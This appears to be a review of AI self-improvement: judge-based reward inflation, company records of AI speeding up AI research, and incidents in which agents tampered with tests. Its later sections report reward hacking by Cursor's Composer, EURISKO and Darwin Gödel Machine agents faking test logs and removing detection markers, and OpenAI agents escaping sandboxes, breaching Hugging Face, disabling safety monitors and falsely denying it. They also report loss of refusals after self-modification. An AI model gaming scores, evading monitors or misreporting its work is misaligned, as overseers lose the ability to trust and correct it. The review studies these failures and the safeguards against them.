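The inflation in meta-rewarding appeared in a comparison with old answers, whereas *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used an independent answer key. A Qwen3 model with four billion weights solved school mathematics problems, judged its own solutions and trained on the verdicts with DPO. It had no access to the key, either as solver or as judge. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

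The pass rate combines right and wrong answers:

pass rate = accuracy × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

Before training, 20.9% of the answers were correct. The judge accepted 96.4% of these and 65.1% of the wrong ones, for an overall acceptance rate of about 71.6%. More than two-thirds of the accepted answers were wrong, so training rewarded many errors from the start. To find out whether the judge had become laxer, Zhou had the original judge grade the trained model's wrong answers on a smaller set of problems. It accepted 89% of them, compared with 65% before training, which indicates that the errors themselves had become more convincing.

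Judges from other model families were also fooled more often. A panel that required three of them to agree still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. Making the judge write its own answer before using the one it had to assess worked much better, cutting the share of wrong answers accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. To accept a wrong answer, the judge would now have to make the same mistake independently. This method works only if the judge can solve the problem, and it has no obvious equivalent for essays.

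Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's written reasoning. When the model could reason, its accuracy started at 83.6% and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only 8.6 points. The gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers, so it can be largest on hard tasks, where people most need a substitute for an answer key.

A control run with true rewards shows whether the judge caused a lack of progress. In Zhou's control run, rewards based on exact answers raised accuracy by 3 points without inflating the pass rate. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 1.5 billion weights, whose accuracy rose by 5.4 points with true rewards but stayed flat with a model judge. In one case, the judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

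Judges do not always fail in this way. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), researchers trained a small model with a judge that estimated the probability of each answer being right. Over 100 updates, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below true accuracy. Stronger judges also helped in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Every model eventually earned nearly the maximum reward, but only those whose judges had reasoned before scoring showed lasting improvement when a separate judge scored them. The separate judge was also a language model, so convincing errors might have misled it too.

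*VeriEvolve* (2026) reviews systems that change their evaluators and finds that each still tests the new evaluator against something outside the loop, such as human judgments, a benchmark or a formal checker. One system lets agents revise their own benchmark but keeps Lean, a program that verifies proofs, fixed. Lean cannot become more lenient, and a confident style cannot affect its results. But it can check only formal statements, so it cannot evaluate most writing and research.

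Human labels cover more kinds of work but can go out of date. Meta-rewarding's gain in agreement with humans probably faded because the model's answers had moved away from the human-written ones in the test. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) found the same weakness in robots and self-driving systems. A judge inside the training loop was reliable on the data used to build it but became less reliable as the system changed. In one run, researchers updated the judge with examples that contained no failures, and it then missed the next version's failures. A sealed judge, which played no part in training, exposed the errors, much as AIDE²'s private scores exposed rewrites that only looked better. A fixed set of old examples can show that a judge has become more lenient, but finding new kinds of convincing errors requires independent checks of the changed agent's work.

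## Company records of AI changing how AI is trained

The companies that build AI models also use them to change the software and training behind new ones. Their records come from real products and training runs, so they show which changes were worth keeping. But few of the records include a comparison group, and the companies often introduced new models, staff and methods at the same time. This makes it hard to tell how much of an improvement came from AI.

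### A faster kernel for training Gemini

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses Gemini language models to improve computer programs. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a programmer supplies instructions, initial code and an evaluator program that scores new versions. The models propose edits, and AlphaEvolve compiles and scores the results. It stores only the highest-ranked correct programs as starting points for further edits.

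The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data centre scheduling, circuit designs and matrix multiplication kernels among the programs that AlphaEvolve has improved. One of these kernels was used to train Gemini. The blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 writes in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026) that AlphaEvolve made this kernel 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's total training time by about 1%.

The 23% kernel speedup and the 1% cut in training time are consistent if the kernel took up about 5% of training time. Running 23% faster cuts the kernel's own time by 1 − 1/1.23 ≈ 19%, and 19% of 5% is about 1%. Even eliminating the kernel's running time would have saved only about 5%. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the overall gain.

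Kernels suit this method because a program can check that the new version computes the right result and then time it against the old one. This direct comparison leaves little doubt about what caused the speed-up. Gemini models proposed the code, and people supplied the evaluator that determined which versions were kept.

The 1% figure was still the one being cited in November 2026. A larger and more recent figure, from OpenAI, is a 20% cut in the cost of running a model rather than training it. The cut came from kernels written by its model GPT-5.6 Sol together with other engineering work, so it does not measure Sol's contribution alone. OpenAI uses a separate tool to verify Sol's kernels. Sol also designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the architecture of its own draft model, a smaller model that proposes several tokens at a time for the main model to check.

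### Retraining a product on its users' reactions

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in coding model called Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company retrains this model on its users' reactions in cycles of about five hours:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version's work.
2. A program turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
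3. Reinforcement learning updates all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites and releases it if the results show no significant decline.

The cycle is short so that the model learns from reactions to its current behaviour rather than an older version's. The training program generates each change and Cursor decides whether to release it, so Composer makes no decisions about its own training.

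Cursor also ran an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Unlike Tencent's offline test of MoE-CL, this test measured the effect on people using the product. The gains are small, though, and the first two measures are close to what the training rewards. Edits might also stay in the code more often because the model avoids difficult ones.

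Cursor's Composer model at one point learned to avoid difficult edits. It was penalised for bad code but not for code it didn't write, so it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky changes. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

Another case of reward hacking involved invalid tool calls, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Cursor originally discarded examples containing these calls, so training made ordinary failed attempts less probable but did not discourage invalid calls. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to notice than a benchmark does, but in the case of the risky edits, staff monitoring revealed the problem.

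An earlier Cursor model, Tab, suggests code as the user types. Cursor reports that after training on whether users accepted its suggestions, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users gave it as many opportunities as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the benefit came from leaving out suggestions users did not want.

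### How much of Anthropic's code Claude writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that as of May, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It is probably a little low because the tracking has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automated tools.

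Claude's share of the lines of code does not measure its share of the work, because Anthropic's engineers still set the goals, direct Claude and review the results. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated how eight times as much code affects research output. He calculates that researchers' total output has more than doubled if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, although others at METR disagree. For example, in a common economic model where research depends equally on code and on everything else, multiplying code by eight while everything else stays the same multiplies output by √8 ≈ 2.8. The gain is smaller if the new code is wordier or less useful.

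In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 research employees how much they produced with its latest model compared with working without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which the company believes is somewhat too high. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately.

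An automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed code change before it can be merged. A test on past changes found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's website claude.ai. People also review the code, but they have become a bottleneck because Claude writes it faster than they can read it.

The merged-code figures can be compared only with Anthropic's own past figures. In a better-controlled test, Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Real training programs leave less room for improvement, so Anthropic does not treat the 52-fold result as a real-world speed-up.

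Models were less reliable at choosing what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and had models suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judging model rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

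By September, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). "Leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

Faster coding does not necessarily mean that models improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this question. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

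The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 times |
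| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or method. METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The team was not unanimous about the overall judgement. If Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow, the later acceleration would also look larger than it was.

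METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old rate and the causes simply add up, the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one without AI, and AI adds the remaining 0.8. If the overall rate is 1.3 times the old one, AI adds only about 0.2, and if it is 3 times the old one, AI adds 1.6.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but other explanations are harder to rule out. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this figure little weight, and it is far higher than any estimate of how much faster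 the models are improving.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said these details could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence removed, but readers cannot repeat the analysis and have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

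Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that benchmarks favour tasks with automatically checkable answers, the same tasks that current training methods improve. Progress on them may not extend to choosing research questions or abandoning a failed approach. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so the objection applies mainly to reading it as a measure of research as a whole. METR's conclusion is still significant because its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

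### OpenAI's self-improvement index

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes an internal OpenAI benchmark built from real research tasks. Models have to debug research systems, speed up kernels, improve training recipes, run machine learning experiments and improve another model. Sol beat its predecessor, GPT-5.5, by 16.2 points. The benchmark is a fair test of which model is better at these tasks, since all models are given the same ones, but a gain in points cannot be converted into a gain in research speed.

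OpenAI also used Sol to post-train Luna, a smaller model in the same family. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes a model's skills and behaviour. A researcher approved the run in advance by giving Sol a short instruction to find suitable settings, choose processors, start the training program and check that it was running properly.

An OpenAI employee, Jason Liu, later explained that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol had to adapt them to a smaller model, which he said would have taken two senior researchers perhaps two extra weeks. That substantial saving is an estimate, since nobody did the same job without Sol for comparison. Adapting existing settings is also far from inventing a new training method. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

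### Practical value and causes

Laboratory runs can exaggerate the value of a change, because the test tasks may suit it unusually well or the starting agent may be unusually poor. A change in a company's product has to work with existing software and unpredictable users, and justify its cost. If the company keeps it, that is good evidence of practical value. A company can tell that a shorter training run saves money without using a benchmark.

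Causes are easier to identify in laboratory experiments than in company records. AIDE², for example, kept the models, budgets and tasks fixed while only the harness changed. A company hires people, buys processors and adopts new models at the same time. The records with the clearest comparisons also report the smallest effects, such as a 1% cut in Gemini's training time or a 3% fall in complaints to Composer. The larger figures, such as eight times as much code or twice the rate of progress, come from comparisons with earlier periods.

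A controlled experiment could randomly forbid AI on some tasks, but this is becoming difficult. METR (2026) found that developers in such a study avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, the experiment will probably underestimate AI's effect.

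### Whether a company of people and models is a "self"

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Anthropic's engineers set goals for Claude, and an OpenAI researcher told Sol to train a different model. Even AlphaEvolve relies heavily on people. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide it to valid mathematical solutions. On this view, AI companies are using their products to make better products, as a toolmaker might use its lathes to build new ones. Koch's objection to counting the trainer as part of the system also applies to counting the whole company.

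Acceleration depends on feedback, however we define the "self" in self-modification. If better models help people build the next models sooner, progress can speed up even with people involved at every stage. Anthropic argues that this speedup could continue even if Claude never becomes good at choosing research directions, because each person could direct much more work.

The reply is right that feedback does not require an independent machine, but the feedback may be weak. A 1% saving shortens a 100-day training run by one day, which does little to speed up the next improvement. The reply also does not justify the word "self", which suggests that nobody outside the model chooses or approves the changes. According to the ABC News article, some companies apply "recursive self-improvement" to any contribution by AI to better models, while others reserve it for AI that does the work fully autonomously.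 AlphaEvolve's kernel already meets the first definition, but none of these records meets the second.

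## Reports of agents that altered their tests or lost safeguards

Some self-modifying agents have raised their scores by tampering with how they were measured. Others became more willing to carry out harmful requests after changing to do better at their tasks. The evidence of tampering comes mostly from reports of single cases, while researchers have studied the loss of safeguards in controlled experiments.

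### The rule that took credit in EURISKO

EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976, used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try to generalise it". These heuristics could also create, change and delete other heuristics. Each had a "worth" from 0 to 1,000 that recorded how useful it had been, and the program tended to prefer heuristics with higher worth. Using this method, it designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982.

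Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), describes one of the first heuristics that the program wrote for itself, which soon had a worth of 999. The researchers couldn't see why until they watched it run and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture.

The trick was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He finally put a small part of the code in a protected "meta-level" that the rest of the system could not modify. Wu and colleagues' statistical Gödel machine requires the same kind of protected layer.

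Another heuristic called for deleting every heuristic that EURISKO had written. By luck, EURISKO deleted this one among the first, which ended the problem. Stored copies of the deleted heuristics would have helped, but protecting the scores would not have, because this heuristic did not alter them.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine defeated a detector

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes pretended to use their tools. Sakana AI describes one case in which an agent wrote a fake log showing that its tests had run and passed. The log stayed in the model's context, so the agent later treated its code as tested.

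The researchers then asked the system to reduce this behaviour. They added markers so that a scoring function could distinguish real tool use from invented tool use. Many of the agents' edits addressed the problem, but some agents removed the markers, although the instructions explicitly forbade this. They included the agent with the perfect score mentioned earlier, which did not need to alter the scoring function because it could remove the markers that the function relied on.

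The researchers could detect the tampering because the archive let them trace the code from one version to the next and find the edit that removed the markers. This kind of inspection works because people can read an edit to a program, but they can't read a change to billions of weights in the same way. In the main benchmark runs, Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour.

### OpenAI's disclosures in 2026

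In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into part of OpenAI's own research network.

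On 19 July, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

Two further cases in October began with ordinary programming work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that one agent switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later, another removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

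The company has not determined whether these two agents followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. The agent that silenced the alerts had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it may have applied that instruction too broadly. The false denial is harder to explain as excessive obedience, although an agent can also misreport its work by mistake.

### Why the agents attacked the scoring

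OpenAI attributes the July incident partly to how the main model involved was trained. During an earlier training run that contributed to that model, agents increasingly searched for evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this behaviour. The agents also adopted one another's goals and rarely gave up. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board.

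METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the text that counted as proof of success. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and they spent much of their later effort studying this check and trying to mislead it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so this work did not improve their scores.

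OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, while METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. METR's explanation fits the later stages better, because by then most of the agents had an answer that would have passed.

Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) reports that some agents tried to conceal their behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), one of METR's investigators, writes in a summary of the same investigation that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Both can be true, since most of the concealment the investigators saw was aimed at the automated scorer.

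These findings about motive are based on the agents' written reasoning, which may leave out part of the cause. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, though they describe those AI readers as often unreliable. The investigators did not examine the events of 19 July or the October cases, so their findings do not explain why agents changed evaluation settings or removed monitors.

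### From single cases to rates

One well-documented case shows that a failure can happen, but estimating how often it happens also requires knowing how many agents had the opportunity and did nothing wrong. Most of these reports omit that number. The July incident is a partial exception, because METR states that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, the 1,200 on the message board were at most 6% of them. That figure comes from one unusual test, with reduced safeguards and many tasks that may have been impossible, so it would be a poor guide to how agents behave in ordinary work.

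Whether an incident becomes public also depends on the company. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about agents that had used an outside website as a message board. A rise in published cases could therefore reflect more misbehaviour, better detection or greater openness. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations, which could take weeks or months per incident, into whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether the planned remedies address the causes.

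### Changing the test and changing oneself

The agents in OpenAI's disclosures changed evaluation settings, records and monitors, but their ability to do the assigned work stayed the same. None of the disclosures describes an agent that rewrote its own weights or harness, and altering a grader does not by itself count as self-modification. A monitor is a borderline case because it can be part of the harness, but removing it affects what people can see rather than how the agent solves a task.

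If an agent has only tampered with a test, people can repair the damage by rerunning the agent on an intact test to learn its true score, but changes the agent makes to itself affect all its later work.

Tampering with a test becomes self-modification when the corrupted score determines which version of the agent survives or what training rewards. Suppose a model attempts an impossible task eight times. One attempt cheats and gets a reward of 1, and the other seven fail honestly and get 0. The simple form of GRPO subtracts the average reward, 0.125, from each attempt's reward, so the cheating attempt has an advantage of 0.875 and each honest failure has −0.125. The update therefore makes cheating more likely. If all eight attempts had been honest, the weights would not have changed. Impossible tasks are especially risky in training because only cheating can earn a reward on them.

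### Refusals before and after self-modification

An agent can also become less safe without altering its tests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). In two experiments, they gave the original and changed agents the same requests for harmful code and measured how often each agent refused and how often the requests succeeded. They then tried to reverse the loss of safety by adding a short warning to the agent's instructions.

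| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In the memory experiment, the agent worked through three rounds of SWE-bench tasks, summarised its strategies and then worked with those summaries in its prompt. Its model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, kept the same weights. Refusals fell by 45 points, although the lessons came from ordinary software repairs. Harm rose by less, because about a quarter of the requests ended with neither a refusal nor working harmful code. The comparison measures the overall effect of the summaries and doesn't isolate the effect of the agent having written them. To test that, researchers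 would have to give the same agent equally long notes written by people.

The workflow experiment also kept the weights fixed. An automatic search revised the workflow for 20 rounds, guided only by scores on programming problems. The final version wrote three independent solutions and combined them in a step that preferred detailed answers. This looks harmless, but a refusal is rarely the most detailed answer. If each attempt refused 36.3% of the time independently, and the system refused only when all three did, the refusal rate would be

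0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

which is close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are not really independent, so this is a rough check. It does suggest that much of the loss could come from trying three times, with no change in the model's own readiness to refuse.

Self-training weakened safety in every model that learned from tasks it had generated. Safety declined gradually in one series of measurements, taken every ten updates over 200 updates. In another experiment, an agent that operates a computer practised on tasks designed around its recent failures. Afterwards it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

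Memory can also cause an agent's behavior to change suddenly. A simulated customer-service agent behaved safely until about the sixtieth round, when it began to offer refunds too freely. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Each check used only ten requests, so the exact timing is unreliable.

Shao and colleagues tested this weakness more widely with 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance. The agents' actions were unsafe in an average of 71.8% of cases when their memory contained misleading past successes, and in none when they had no memory. The researchers wrote these memories themselves, so the test does not measure how often agents would learn bad lessons on their own.

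In the tool tests, eight models each created a tool for one task and could reuse it in a second task with a hidden security risk. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, either because the tool was faulty or because the agent used it carelessly. This figure does not measure a loss of safety, because there is no comparison from before the change and an agent without self-made tools might also have handled some of these tasks badly.

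Lin and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate attacks rather than accidental decline. Resetting an agent ordinarily removes the effect of a malicious instruction, but a self-modifying agent may save the instruction in its memory or turn it into a new tool, so that it keeps affecting the agent after the attacker has gone. In Hermes, an open-source framework designed around self-modification, the built-in security scanner blocked only one of 40 such attacks.

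### Scorers and records out of the agent's reach

EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine show why the evaluator needs effective protection. A written instruction did not stop agents from removing the markers, and safeguards stored in editable code could themselves be changed. Lin and colleagues point out that any safety check inside the part an agent may redesign becomes another thing for the agent to optimise. Zhang and colleagues suggest an unmodifiable component that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it, but they did not build one.

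The July incident is some evidence that separation works. Agents altered some of the action logs they could reach, but Greenblatt and the other investigators did not see them change the original records behind the transcripts between 7 and 13 July. Those records made the investigation possible. Separation can fail by accident, as when AIDE²'s agent repaired the script that scored it.

### Isolated copies and additional safeguards

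Running a modified copy in a sandbox limits the damage that a bad edit can do. Zhang and colleagues also set time limits and restricted network access. OpenAI's sandboxes failed because they shared a service for installing software, which the agents used to contact each other and to get out. The company is now building its network controls so that breaking into one service does not give access to the others.

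Other safeguards can reduce agents' tendency to break out. OpenAI built a new test after the incident and found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions used in ChatGPT. However, this result comes from the company's own test of a known failure. A hundredfold reduction would also still leave some failures at this scale. For example, a rate of 1% would fall to 0.01%, or two agents in 20,000.

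### Logs that someone reads

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive helped because researchers looked at it. OpenAI also had warnings but did not act on several of them in time. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the estimate may be too favourable. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

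### What rollback can undo

Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, is simple for prompts, memories and code, and a system can delete a separate adapter just as cleanly. Restoring a saved copy of the weights from before a bad update also erases everything the model learned afterwards. Lin and colleagues note that nobody can precisely remove the effect of one update and keep the rest.

Restoring an agent's environment is not enough if the agent stays the same. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service that its agents had misused, which incidentally erased their message board. By 8 July, agents had created a new one. Rollback also cannot delete data that an agent has already copied elsewhere. After the incident, OpenAI repaired its systems and quarantined the main model's weights.

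### Human approval and repeated safety tests

A person can review a large change before it takes effect, as in *Infinity Machine*, where unusually large gains require human review. In OpenAI's related system for long tasks, a monitor reviews the whole course of the work and can pause it to let the user decide whether to continue. There is little direct evidence of how many bad changes such reviews catch. Reviewers need to see the actual edit, not just the agent's description of it, since one agent denied removing its monitor.

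There is better evidence for testing safety after every change, because Shao and colleagues found both gradual and sudden losses of safety that task scores would not reveal. Each new version should be compared with the original agent as well as the previous version. Suppose an agent refuses 99% of harmful requests, each change lowers this by one point, and the rule rejects any drop of more than two points from the previous version. The rule would accept the first 30 changes, leaving a refusal rate of 69%. The same limit measured from the original agent would reject the third change.

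A bad change is easier to reject with such a test than to repair. The warnings in the table recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals. Additional safety training after self-training raised one model's safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Discarding a change that fails the test is therefore safer than adopting it with a warning.

The safety tests need the same protection as any other score, since an agent that studies its scorer may learn to pass them without becoming safer. OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. In the earlier example with eight attempts, such graders could also reward an honest report that the task was impossible, so training could reinforce honest reporting as well as cheating.
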